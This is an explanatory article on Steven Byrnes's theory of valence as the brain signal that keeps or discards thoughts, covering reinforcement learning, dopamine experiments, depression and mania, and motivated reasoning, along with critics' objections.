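# Steven Byrnes's Valence Series: A Theory of the Brain Signal That Keeps or Discards Thoughts

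## What Byrnes means by valence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "valence" to mean a brain signal that determines what happens to a thought. For example, a person who thinks "I could open the window right now" sometimes gets up and opens it, and sometimes moves on to another thought. Byrnes proposes that the difference is due to valence. When it is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action, and when it is negative, the brain discards the thought and finds a new one. Psychologists and neuroscientists already use "valence" for dozens of other things, including pleasantness, so his claim is easy to misunderstand.

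Byrnes is a research fellow at the Astera Institute and a physicist by training. Since 2021 he has worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at all kinds of intellectual work. He focuses on "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical kind that would use learning algorithms like those of the human brain. If anyone builds such a system, its motives will come from mechanisms similar to those behind human motives, so he considers how a brain comes to want things to be a question for AI safety.

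The valence series began as a plan for one short post covering two ideas Byrnes had, one about social status and the other about narcissistic personality disorder. It grew to five posts totaling 26,000 words, which he published in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. At the end he admitted that the work had given him no new concrete ideas for programming a safe AGI, though he had already published an alignment plan that relies on valence.

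The opening post, *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), defines the signal and the algorithm around it. The second post covers desires, values and moral reasoning, and the third covers beliefs and concepts. In the fourth, Byrnes argues that liking or admiring someone means your brain assigns that person positive valence, and he proposes an innate drive to be liked. In the fifth, on mental health, he argues that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, and raising it something much like mania. He also explained narcissistic personality disorder as extreme valence, but withdrew that hypothesis in May 2026. An appendix covers pleasure.

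### Reinforcement learning and the loop

Byrnes takes his vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. A reward function computes the score based only on what is happening now. In a video game, it might add points for picking up a coin and subtract them for taking damage. Because the reward for a good move often comes later, many programs also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The steps of a walk to the sweet shop bring no reward, but their value is high because there is candy at the end.

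In an "actor-critic" program, the actor chooses what to do, and the critic uses past rewards to estimate how good that choice is. The critic's estimate is the value function. "Model-based" means the program also has a model of the world, so it can predict the result of an action before taking it.

Byrnes holds that the brain does actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, and he means something fairly modest by "model-based". For example, a child has a model of the world in which the toy store sells balls. If a ball fails to bounce, the child corrects the model and stops expecting that ball to bounce. A child who wants a bouncy ball then uses the model in deciding to buy another. If the child drops the ball on their foot and it hurts, reinforcement makes doing so again seem like a bad idea. Byrnes does not think the brain runs any published algorithm.

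The loop starts when what Byrnes calls the thought generator, the brain's learned world-model, produces a thought, which can be a plan, a memory, a perception or a mixture of these. Other circuits assess the thought using a learned valence guess and innate drives, and the result is its valence. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought stays active and gets stronger. If such a thought contains a plan to move right now, the brain will probably send the muscles their commands. If it is one step in a sequence, such as a line in the middle of a song, the next step follows. If the valence is strongly negative, the brain discards the thought, the thought generator produces another, partly at random, and the brain assesses that one.

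Someone working on an algebra problem thinks, "What if I subtract 3 from both sides? Nope, that won't work." In Byrnes's terms, the idea had negative valence, even though it wasn't painful, because the person dropped it and went back to looking for another. The brain doesn't have to discard the whole thought. Byrnes thinks that thoughts consist of parts, and that some mechanism tries to replace the bad parts and keep the good ones where possible. Over time, the brain learns to stop producing thoughts with negative valence at all.

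Byrnes compares valence to the way a bacterium moves. Because a bacterium cannot steer towards food, it swims straight ahead while things are going well (a "run") and otherwise turns at random and sets off again (a "tumble"). Positive valence is like a run, in that the brain carries on with the current thought, including any plans for later, while negative valence makes it discard the thought and try another. Byrnes suspects that this is more than an analogy and that the human signal descends in an unbroken line from a similar one in wormlike ancestors 600 million years ago, though he labels this a guess.

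In Byrnes's theory, valence is a single signal at the end of a complicated calculation. He borrows the phrase "final common pathway" from the study of movement, where many brain systems influence the motor neurons of the spinal cord but the muscles respond only to what those neurons send. Valence also mixes two functions from reinforcement learning, the reward function and the value function. Pain can make valence negative immediately, as a reward function would, while the idea of walking to get candy has positive valence because of what comes later, as with a value function.

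### Actions, imagined feelings and pleasure

Valence belongs to thoughts, so an action has no valence of its own. For a person with mixed feelings about going to the gym, the thought "I will go to the gym, thus following through on my New Year's Resolution" may have positive valence, while "I will go to the loud and cold and smelly gym" may have negative valence, although both describe the same trip. Whether the person goes depends on which thought is in mind at the time. Valence also doesn't measure whether going would be wise.

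People can also imagine a valence without having it. According to Byrnes, this is possible because the thought generator receives a copy of the valence signal as sense data, alongside sight and hearing. It learns to predict valence as it learns to predict sights, and can then imagine either. Someone who says "in that situation, I would be so incredibly angry!" probably has a slightly raised pulse and slightly clenched hands. They are imagining great anger while feeling mild annoyance. Similarly, a person who imagines a party as having negative valence may picture themselves leaving early, but if the real valence of the thought is negative, they stop thinking about the party. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because an imagined valence is part of the thought, and so it can change the real one.

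Pleasure is the hardest concept to distinguish from valence. A person who feels cold goes upstairs for a sweater. The person doesn't enjoy climbing the stairs but does it anyway, so by Byrnes's definition the thought had positive valence. He explains that the thought is "I'm getting a sweater" rather than "I'm walking up the stairs", and that it includes the expected warmth. People speak of pleasure only when the good thing is happening now, as during a back massage.

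Byrnes calls the pleasant or unpleasant side of a state its hedonic tone. In Appendix A of the series, he proposes that hedonic tone is a separate signal that comes from innate circuitry and feeds into the calculation of valence. The final valence is a weighted average of hedonic tone and the valence guess. On the stairs, the hedonic tone is a little negative and the guess is clearly positive, so the average is positive. Hedonic tone also trains the guess. Ten seconds of enjoyable massage raise the learned estimate for that state of mind, so the idea of a massage, which overlaps with it, has some appeal the next week. Dwelling on the memory too often reduces that appeal, because the learning continues without an actual massage.

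Readers objected that much human pleasure could not come from innate circuits, since the genome can hardly contain a detector for an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project. Byrnes answers that the circuit is innate but many of its inputs are learned and depend on what the person is thinking, and he added a note saying so in April 2026. He points to programs whose designers reward them for satisfying their curiosity, which is also a reward for something internal. This answer removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how the genome wires up such a circuit for friendship. When he wrote the appendix, Byrnes did not know the mechanism behind most social drives.

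Byrnes said he had put much less thought into the appendix than into the five posts, and that there was maybe a 30% chance he would come to think it importantly wrong in a year or two. That period has passed, and he has amended the text at least twice but kept its main claim.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives valence two roles that Byrnes separates. In *On Valence* (2023), he treats it as both the common currency of intuitive decisions, in people and other animals, and the thing that makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant, such as the hurt in pain or the badness of grief. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, while his opponents treat it as a command about the experience itself, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!".

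Carruthers and Byrnes differ partly in how they use the word "valence". Carruthers relies on models of choice in which the brain combines the value of an outcome, its likelihood and the effort of getting it, with the effort counting as negative valence. In the sweater example, the brain combines one valence for the warmth and another for the stairs into an overall value. Byrnes calls this overall value "valence".

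The rest is a real disagreement about the brain. Carruthers reports that positive and negative valence depend on largely distinct networks. The positive network links the ventral striatum with part of the orbitofrontal cortex, while the negative network mostly links the amygdala, the anterior insula and a different part of the orbitofrontal cortex. A single signal like the one Byrnes describes would have to be downstream of both.

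One of Carruthers's arguments against the command theory also bears on Byrnes. People stare at a gruesome accident precisely because it is horrible. If negative valence meant "less of this!", they should look away, and if it threw thoughts out, as Byrnes holds, they should quickly stop thinking about the accident. Byrnes's reply, which he makes about pain and anxious rumination, is that a separate mechanism, "involuntary attention", holds such thoughts in place. That may be right, but then the persistence of unpleasant thoughts is no longer evidence against the theory, which raises the question of what evidence would count against it.

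### Is it a tautology?

Byrnes writes that "We do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost tautological. He asks readers to think of a time when they did something that felt purely negative, and tells anyone who finds an example that they are using the word "valence" differently than he does. In his account, something must have motivated them, such as the wish to get it over with, morbid curiosity, or the kind of person they want to be, and that made the thought positive on balance.

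No behaviour could count against the claim when it is put this way. If a person does the dreaded thing, we can say they had a hidden motive, and if they act without any motive, as when a hand jerks back from a stove, we can call the action involuntary and outside the theory. The maxim that people always do what they most want has the same problem. The sweater and gym examples therefore only illustrate how Byrnes uses his term and cannot support the theory.

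Byrnes has a good but limited answer. The near-tautology identifies which signal he is talking about, and he grants that a critic may deny that such a signal exists. A commenter on the post asked whether valence might be just a summary of competition among thoughts, much as "fitness" summarises natural selection, or else something spread across many brain systems. Byrnes rejected both options and made a claim about cells that could be false. He wrote that in very simple animals, valence is literally the collective firing of a population of dopamine neurons, and that in mammals this is still roughly true, with "a whole bunch of caveats and footnotes".

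Seth Herd, who worked on computational models of the brain from his doctorate in 2006 until 2022, commented under the same post. He thought the theory was true and important, and wrote that he had reached the same conclusion over a career studying dopamine and higher cognition. He also wrote that "the evidence isn't adequate to firmly establish that dopamine signals valence", which was part of the reason he gave for never writing the idea up himself. His doubt about the neuroscience counts for more because he is sympathetic to the theory. He commented on a draft of the post, he is now a fellow at the same institute as Byrnes, and in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) he recommends the series for its account of the psychology.

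### What dopamine neurons encode

Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Neurons in the midbrain release it in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, among other places. The leading theory of what it does there, whose history Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review, is that it reports a reward prediction error: the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. In the simplest version,

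error = reward now + value of the new state − value of the old state.

An unexpected food pellet produces a large prediction error. Once the animal has learned that the pellet follows a tone, the error occurs at the tone, and the pellet no longer produces one.

This differs from valence, because an error is zero when everything goes as expected, whereas in Byrnes's account the valence of a massage stays positive for as long as the massage is enjoyable. The two are more alike when one thought replaces another. If the new thought seems more promising than the last, the estimated value rises and the error is positive. If it seems less promising, the error is negative, so an error signal would sort new thoughts much as valence is supposed to. (Real bacteria also respond to whether conditions are improving, rather than to how good they are.) But an error signal would not keep a good thought in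 place once the novelty had gone.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum in 14 rats, using a sensor that fluoresces when dopamine is present. In the first phase, the rats met cues that meant nothing to them, without any food: A always came before B, and C before D. Dopamine responses to all four cues faded, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, fell faster and further than those to A and C (p = 0.0006 in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum that researchers most often link with reward). If dopamine tracked only value, the cues should have produced only a response to novelty, which would have faded equally for all four.

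Tests on two smaller groups helped rule out other explanations. In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order so that B and D came first and unannounced, and the response to them returned at once. In six others, they swapped the pairings so that D followed A. Dopamine rose again, this time over one to three seconds, so the response depended on which cue the rat had learned to expect. When the experimenters then paired B with food pellets in the original 14 rats, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors. The dopamine responses in the final test did not fit. Control rats looked for food more often after A than after C, as expected if they had linked A to B and B to food, but their dopamine responses to the two cues were alike.

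Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal, used for learning about value among other things. This complicates Byrnes's theory but does not refute it. A burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens may mean "better than expected" or only "not what was expected", and surprise alone is no basis for keeping or discarding a thought. Byrnes believes that the brain contains several reinforcement learning systems and that only the main one uses valence, so the other signals might belong to narrower systems, such as the one that fine-tunes movement. However, a clean division between the systems looks unlikely. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) notes that single dopamine neurons often carry reward prediction errors and other information at once.

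Dopamine recordings do reflect value at some sites. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026), monkeys moved their eyes to a target that indicated whether a large or a small reward was coming. Dopamine varied with reward size at slightly under half of the recording sites (8 of 16 in the caudate nucleus and 9 of 21 in the putamen, both parts of the striatum). At all but one of those 17 sites, the large reward brought more dopamine, which is what a valence signal would look like.

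A third experiment suggests that the value may instead be in the cells that dopamine trains. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) let mice choose between actions and rewarded them only with direct stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons, together with a sound. This was enough to make neurons in the striatum represent the value of each action. In that experiment, dopamine trains something like a valence guess rather than being the valence itself.

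All of these animals were responding to cues and rewards. None of these studies tested whether a dopamine signal keeps a thought in mind or discards it, which is Byrnes's own part of the theory. He has described what researchers observe as "a giant mess of dozens of signals", rather than the one clean signal of the older picture. He has detailed views on how dopamine and the circuits around it work, but has chosen not to publish most of them because they might help people build AGI without helping to make it safe. That is understandable, but it leaves experimenters without a named set of mammalian neurons in which to look for valence.

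## How a thought gets its valence

Byrnes gives two main reasons why a thought can be positive or negative. Either an innate drive is marking it as good or bad at that moment, or the brain is guessing its valence from what such thoughts have usually got in the past. When a hungry person bites into a good meal, a drive sets the valence of whatever they are thinking about, presumably the food. On the way to the restaurant, the drive has no food to respond to yet, so the valence comes from the learned guess. Byrnes calls it an override when a drive sets the valence in place of the guess.

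An innate drive is a circuit that the genome specifies. Byrnes places most of this circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. Some drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good, others underlie compassion, revenge and guilt, and he suspects there are hundreds more. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), he warns against confusing drives with goals. A drive is a mechanism that produces a certain signal in a certain situation, whereas people can only have a goal like "get out of debt" once they have learned what debt is. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains that the reward for a mouse is a signal in its brain, not the cheese it eats. Eating the cheese will probably set off that signal if the mouse is hungry.

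Byrnes claims that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives, often very indirectly. This is hard to test while the list of drives is incomplete, because anyone can attribute a puzzling desire to an undiscovered drive. One commenter objected that the drives were "a diverse basket". Byrnes agreed and said that understanding them in detail was a major research interest of his.

### How the brain learns the guess

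In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (written in 2022, revised in 2024), Byrnes describes a circuit with a switch that determines whether the guess becomes the actual valence or a drive supplies the valence instead. He adds that the real brain probably has settings in between, which fits the weighted average in his appendix on pleasure. A full override would then give the drive all the weight.

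As long as the guess passes through and the thought stays the same, the brain learns nothing, because the guess is checked against itself. Overrides correct the guess. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about fear, which he thinks the brain predicts with a similar circuit. The psychiatrist David Burns was afraid of heights in high school, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not come back. Byrnes thinks a circuit in the brainstem eventually overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and the mismatch retrained the predictor. He admits that this "kinda feels like speculation piled on top of speculation", though he believes it.

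The brain also learns when one thought gives way to another. Byrnes says that the process is related to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning in which each estimate moves towards the one that follows it. If X comes just before Y, the textbook rule is

V(X) ← V(X) + α[r + γV(Y) − V(X)].

Here V(X) and V(Y) are the current estimates for X and Y, and r is any reward that arrives in between. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of what comes later, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves each time. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error that dopamine is thought to signal.

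Suppose X is opening Twitter and Y is seeing that someone has liked your post. Let r = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.25, with V(Y) fixed at 0.8 and V(X) starting at 0. On the first visit, V(X) rises by a quarter of 0.8, to 0.2. On the second, the gap between V(Y) and V(X) is 0.6, so V(X) rises by 0.15, to 0.35. After ten visits, V(X) is about 0.75, and opening Twitter is nearly as appealing as seeing the like.

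X and Y can also be thoughts that follow each other only in the mind. In an exchange with a reader, Byrnes discussed the example of Alice punching Beth. Each time Beth replays the memory, she thinks of Alice and then, a fraction of a second later, of the punch, so the thought of Alice becomes more negative even though Alice punched her only once. Mixed feelings should even out in the same way. If a person keeps switching between "I'm keeping my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold", the first thought should gradually become less appealing and the second a little less unpleasant.

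After someone enjoys a warm sweater, Byrnes thinks one learning step can be enough to get them to climb the stairs for it. The idea of getting the sweater is in mind the whole way up, so the pleasure can raise the guess for that idea directly, without having to spread backwards through every stair.

Byrnes leaves the exact algorithm open, but he doubts the textbook version, in which V estimates the sum of all future rewards. He thinks the brain does something closer to predicting the next override, whenever it comes. The two versions agree in the Twitter example and in a game like Go, where the only score comes at the end, but they give different values for a stubbed toe. If the pain counts as −1 per second, a toe that hurts for 40 seconds gives a sum of −40, and one that hurts for 20 seconds gives −20. The next override is −1 in both cases. Byrnes says that he doesn't think of the longer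 pain as twice as bad, and that five minutes later he couldn't tell you which was which. This somewhat favours his version, although he grants that the textbook rule could produce the same result with a more complicated reward function.

### Adding up the parts of a thought

A brain has to guess a thought's valence even if it has never had that thought. Byrnes proposes that the guess is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of the concepts in the thought. If you imagine a teddy bear on your bed, the guess combines your valences for that particular bear, for teddy bears in general, for fuzzy things and for things on your bed. The weights depend on what you are paying attention to.

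This is also how wanting something turns into doing it. A person likes the idea of a sandwich for dinner, then thinks, "I'm gonna walk to Saul's and eat a sandwich there." The new thought includes the sandwich, so it is probably positive too. Since it is also a plan the person can act on, they probably get up and go.

Byrnes's account of a smoker who wants to quit depends on the same idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pleasure of smoking has a valence of +5, that being someone who gave in has −6, and that no drive overrides the guess. When the thought of having a cigarette comes up, the smoker may give 0.8 of their attention to the pleasure and 0.2 to having given in:

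0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = +2.8.

The valence is positive, so they smoke. An hour later the same idea comes up, but this time they see themselves as if from outside, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7:

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−6) = −2.7.

Now they drop the idea because their attention has shifted, though both valences are the same as before. With these numbers, the smoker lights up whenever more than about 55% of their attention is on the pleasure.

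The smoker can also think about the urge itself, and because the urge gets in the way of quitting, the thought "I sometimes feel an urge to smoke" has negative valence. Psychologists call a desire that the person doesn't want to have ego-dystonic. A desire that someone is glad to have, such as an inclination to be honest, is ego-syntonic. Both the urge and the dislike of it are thoughts with a valence, so Byrnes can explain the conflict without a separate higher self. The dislike affects what the smoker does only if it is part of the thought at the moment of choice.

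How a choice would reflect on people has much more influence on what they say than on what they do. When someone announces "I'm gonna quit smoking", they are deciding at that moment whether to say those words. Speaking makes people think about how the listener will take it, so how quitting would reflect on them gets a lot of weight, while the cigarettes they will miss get little because they are some way off. Byrnes stresses that this is true even if the speaker fully intends to quit.

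Byrnes therefore defines a person's values as, more or less, whatever they say when you ask them, and accepts that values in this sense may have little influence on behaviour. Someone can sincerely value being a good friend and be a bad one. Byrnes would conclude that it wasn't really one of their values only if they never felt bad about being a bad friend, denied it, avoided the subject or made excuses. He regards this as mostly a matter of definition, but in practice it means that what people say they value is a poor guide to what they will do, even when they are honest.

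### The trouble with adding

An obvious objection to the weighted sum is that the more you dislike an enemy, the more you may like the idea of fighting them. If the guess is a sum, a more negative enemy should make the whole thought more negative. Byrnes's example was a supporter of Israel who thinks "I will fight against Hamas". In 2023 he replied that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with positive valence, even though plain "Hamas" is negative for that person.

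A commenter called this reply "post-hoc and potentially ad-hoc", arguing that a sum will fit anything if you can invent a new concept for every case that doesn't fit, and that Byrnes had given little reason to expect the brain to always have the right concept available. Another commenter suggested that the brain might learn that "I will fight against X" gets better as X gets worse, without using a sum. Byrnes conceded that he had not justified the claim. He said that little else in the series relied on it except a passage about brainstorming, and that a weaker claim, that valence is approximately linear in some circumstances, would probably be enough.

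In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage. He now claims only that the valence guess is roughly linear. The actual valence is too when the guess passes through, but during an override it need not be linear, and what happens depends on the drive. He thinks overrides explain why people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat, and he has proposed a suitable drive, "Schadenfreude Reward". For how such drives work, the rewrite refers readers to his sketch, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He explains thoughts about avoiding something bad differently. A driver who plans to avoid traffic is mostly imagining clear roads, which are good anyway, or else is switching between anxiety and relief. Byrnes says he isn't sure of the details.

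The rewrite is an improvement because it ties the exceptions to a mechanism already in the theory, but it doesn't fully answer the commenter. Most people like the ideas of helping a friend and fighting an enemy, and dislike the ideas of helping an enemy and fighting a friend. If each guess is an evenly weighted sum of two concepts' valences, the two good plans and the two bad plans have the same total, help + friend + fight + enemy. That total can't be both positive and negative, so at least one guess must be wrong, however much the brain learns. Either a drive corrects the error every time or, as Byrnes first replied, "fighting an enemy" has a valence of its own. He hasn't said how the brain gets such concepts, and thinks parts of the answer are probably too useful to AGI developers to publish.

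The smoker example doesn't depend on how this question is resolved, because it only requires that paying more attention to one part of a thought moves the whole thought's valence towards the valence of that part.

### What it means to like "religion"

Concepts have valences too, even though people rarely think of a concept entirely on its own. Someone who likes the moon will tend to like the thought of looking at it or visiting it. In Byrnes's account, that person's brain has learned to raise the valence of thoughts that involve the moon. The moon itself seems cool to them, but Byrnes thinks this is an illusion.

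If someone likes "religion", their brain uses a rule of thumb that the more a plan or possible future involves religion, the better it seems. The concept covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed trinket that Byrnes once bought in a Vatican gift shop, and few people, after thinking it over, would find all of that good or all of it bad. A strong valence for the whole category will therefore produce some snap judgements that the person would take back on reflection, unless they keep redrawing the category by saying that each bad example isn't really religion. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy, even though "capitalism" is positive for Byrnes and strongly negative for the friend. They can agree mostly because they differ about what counts as capitalism.

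This also explains a kind of argument that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2014, in which people dispute whether to be for or against Israel without disagreeing about any fact, moral principle or policy. One side brings up democracy and shared values, and the other brings up the killing of protesters. In Byrnes's terms, each side gets the other to think of "Israel" just before something good or bad, and temporal-difference learning then transfers some of that valence to "Israel". He finds such arguments annoying and calls them meaningless, but he doesn't think people could give up the rules of thumb behind them, because the brain would then have no way to assess a new plan. He advises asking about specifics, such as whether "communism" means Stalin's, Deng's or that of a small band of hunter-gatherers.

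### Shifting every valence

In *[Valence series] 5. "Valence Disorders" in Mental Health & Personality* (2023), Byrnes asks what would happen if every thought's valence shifted in the same direction. With the invented numbers from the smoker example, a shift of 4 either way is enough to cancel the effect of attention.

| The smoker's attention is mostly on | No shift | Shift of −4 | Shift of +4 |
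|---|---|---|---|
| the pleasure of smoking | +2.8 | −1.2 | +6.8 |
| being someone who gave in | −2.7 | −6.7 | +1.3 |

After the downward shift, the smoker drops the idea of a cigarette no matter how they think about it. The same happens to almost every other plan, including getting out of bed, and Byrnes argues that the result looks a lot like depression. The person keeps only thoughts that would normally score above +4, so Byrnes bets that even someone who is bedridden will still scratch a very itchy bug bite.

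Byrnes uses valence to explain why some actions take effort. Suppose a depressed person wants to want to get up. They search for a way of thinking about getting up that includes every good consequence and leaves out everything unpleasant. With luck, they find a thought with barely positive valence, and they get up. Byrnes thinks this is what people mean when they say they can only do something with great willpower. He expects the same difficulty with deliberate thinking, which also depends on keeping chosen thoughts in mind.

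After the upward shift, the smoker lights up no matter how they think about smoking, and any other plan that comes to mind seems excellent too. Byrnes compares this to mania, with its impulsivity, terrible judgement, unrealistic optimism and high energy.

Byrnes does not think positive valence explains psychosis, although psychosis is a major symptom of mania. Psychosis also occurs in schizophrenia and sometimes in depression, without unusually positive valence. Wanting to see something doesn't make people see it, and patients often hallucinate things they would not want to see. Manic people also tend to drop one idea for the next, whereas their delusions persist. He suspects that psychosis and valence are linked only because both involve the dopamine system.

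Byrnes expects any cause that shifts valence to have other effects as well. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because he can attribute a symptom that doesn't fit to one of those other effects. He thinks most symptoms of depression follow from negative valence, though he doesn't go through them, and he isn't sure whether the loss of pleasure is a cause or a result. He says he has no experience of these conditions and is working from what he has read. The resemblance is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that patients' valence signals have shifted.

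Byrnes also doesn't know what would cause the shift. He imagines a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder for whom washing their hands is a reminder that the disorder is ruining their life, while not washing them means getting ill and dying. Anxiety stops them from thinking about anything else, so every available thought is negative. He acknowledges that this leaves the cause of the disorder unexplained.

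One commenter thought that negative valence might reinforce itself, especially in children. Byrnes saw no strong mechanism for this, but the learning rule can produce it. If the shift enters after the guess, the brain trains the guess on valences that are too low, and the guess keeps falling until overrides stop it. However, Byrnes also pointed out that ketamine or a night without sleep can temporarily relieve severe depression. Recovery that fast would be surprising if the patient had to unlearn thousands of bad guesses, so it suggests a change in the signal itself.

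Another commenter accepted the valence account but argued that the main cause is usually disturbed sleep. On this view, connections between neurons grow stronger during the day, and REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, prunes them back. If the pruning goes wrong, the areas that assess plans suffer first, because they change fastest. The commenter cited the effect of a sleepless night on depression and noted that sleep relieves mania while mania prevents sleep. Byrnes replied that this might make REM sleep a useful target for treatment, but that it did not show that the trouble usually starts there.

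The role of REM sleep is also in doubt. *Sleep Is The Mate Of Death*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the similar idea that depressed people, who have much more REM sleep than others, end up with connections that are too weak. But the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose work the post draws on, thought the best evidence placed the pruning in non-REM sleep. The commenter, however, linked to studies that support pruning in REM sleep.

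In an account he withdrew in May 2026, Byrnes proposed that narcissistic personality disorder stretches valence rather than shifting it, so that almost every thought is either very good or very bad. Tripling the smoker's numbers, for example, turns +2.8 into +8.4 and −2.7 into −8.1. He thought this would explain why patients see the same person as a saint at one time and as irredeemably terrible at another, and why they care so much about admiration. He still thinks some of these ideas are partly right. His new hypothesis, which he has only outlined and says may change, starts with unusually strong physiological arousal when the person receives someone's attention, for example through eye contact.

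## How valence affects beliefs and concepts

People often believe what suits them, but if Byrnes is right about how the brain learns, wishes should have no direct effect on beliefs. The thought generator, which is also the brain's model of the world, learns by predicting upcoming sensory input and correcting its errors. Someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, and the model updates whether or not the person likes it. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes proposes two ways valence can still affect beliefs. It influences which evidence the model learns from, and it is also one of the model's sensory inputs.

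### Choosing the evidence

Valence controls what people do and what they pay attention to, so it affects what they read and whom they talk to. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't make himself believe it by willpower alone, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he was doing. His world-model would learn from those stories as it learns from anything else, and he would end up sincerely believing it.

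Few people are that deliberate. More often, someone already believes something and would dislike doubting it, perhaps because their friends would respect them less or because they would have to rethink a whole subject. They know from experience that taking a good opposing argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt, so the idea of reading one has negative valence from the start, and they probably don't read it. They may wish they were more open-minded, which makes the reluctance ego-dystonic, but it still affects what they do. Motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants, is one cause of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes.

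In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander suggests a similar theory, in which rewards might also shape beliefs themselves slightly, say by 5%. That wouldn't be enough to convince people that they had done their taxes when the tax office kept writing to them, but it could teach them not to check. Byrnes can explain why people don't check without this effect on beliefs, because checking is an action and valence already controls actions.

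### The coconut and the widget

Byrnes also gives a more detailed model, based on brainstorming. Suppose he wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. He keeps the ending in mind ("and then the coconut will be open") and looks for a beginning that would make a plausible story. He likes the ending, so every thought along the way gets some positive valence from it, and he keeps going even if his first ideas are poor.

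Now suppose he has designed a widget and tries to work out how it might fail. He has to keep in mind the ending "and then the widget will fail", which would be embarrassing and mean a lot of extra work. That gives every thought in the search some negative valence, so he avoids starting, or stops at the slightest excuse.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let half of his attention be on the ending and half on the idea he is trying out. An open coconut is worth +4, and hitting it with a rock is a bit messy, at −1:

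0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1.5.

A failed widget is worth −4, and the thought that the hinge might crack is mildly interesting, at +1:

0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5.

The coconut idea survives and the hinge idea doesn't, although the hinge idea is the more appealing of the two in itself.

This argument relies on the disputed claim that valence is roughly linear. Like the smoker example, though, it doesn't need an exact sum, so Byrnes's 2026 revision of the claim does little to weaken it. It also explains why organisations have a separate "red team" look for flaws in a plan. The team's members want the plan to fail, at least while playing that role, so they find the search appealing.

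Herd cites an experiment that fits the model well. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and a rule, and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Most pick a card that could only confirm it and miss one that could refute it. In 2002, Dawson and colleagues falsely told some participants that refuting the rule would weaken evidence that they might die early. About 50% of them searched properly for a counterexample, compared with about 15% of the others. Wanting to find a flaw evidently helped people find it, but the result can't show that the valence of each passing thought was the reason.

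Herd also describes a 2006 study in which Taber and Lodge asked people to judge political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their own side, and they spent most of the extra time finding fault with them. This result can still fit Byrnes's theory, which might seem to predict that they would turn away from such arguments. Presumably they expected to conclude that the arguments were wrong, and they would have liked that conclusion very much.

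That answer is plausible, but it makes the model's prediction depend on which ending a person has in mind, which an experimenter can't see. Byrnes also points out that people sometimes want to fail. A small child who has to do something without help may make a great show of being unable to, to prove that the request was unreasonable. Motivated reasoning would then work in the opposite direction to what an observer expects.

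### The anxious parent

In Byrnes's counterexample to his own model, a teenager misses curfew and a parent thinks of explanations they dread, such as that the child is injured, under arrest or dead. Byrnes considers whether the parent secretly wants the child to be in danger, perhaps to win an argument about letting the child go out, but decides that this would be rare.

He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of attention. He calls attention voluntary when the brain's main reinforcement learning system directs it using valence, and involuntary when anything else does. He thinks an itch draws involuntary attention, through a signal that goes from the nerves to the brainstem and then intervenes directly in the circuits for attention. While the itch lasts, it is hard to think about anything else. Negative valence still discards each thought, but the next one is also about the itch. He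 thinks anxiety keeps the parent's mind on the missing child in the same way.

If this reply is right, an anxious person should jump from one unpleasant thought to another without developing any of them, because valence keeps discarding the thoughts while attention stays fixed on the topic. The parent in Byrnes's invented example does this. Byrnes allows an exception when attention is so narrow that hardly any other thought is possible, in which case the same thought keeps coming back.

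One reader proposed a simpler design. The brain would still estimate how good or bad a situation is, but attention would follow a second estimate of how much further thought would improve things. The parent keeps thinking about the child because thinking might lead to a way to help. This single mechanism would explain both anxiety and ordinary planning, but it doesn't explain the widget example. Finding a flaw early is one of the most useful things a designer can do, so designers would readily look for flaws and wouldn't need red teams. The proposal also struggles to explain thoughts that can't help, such as the parent's tenth guess about what has happened after they have phoned everyone they know.

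A defender could say that people often misjudge how useful more thinking would be, but would then have to explain why people underestimate it for widgets and overestimate it for missing children. Byrnes's two mechanisms already explain both errors. The reader granted that Byrnes's version might fit motivated reasoning better.

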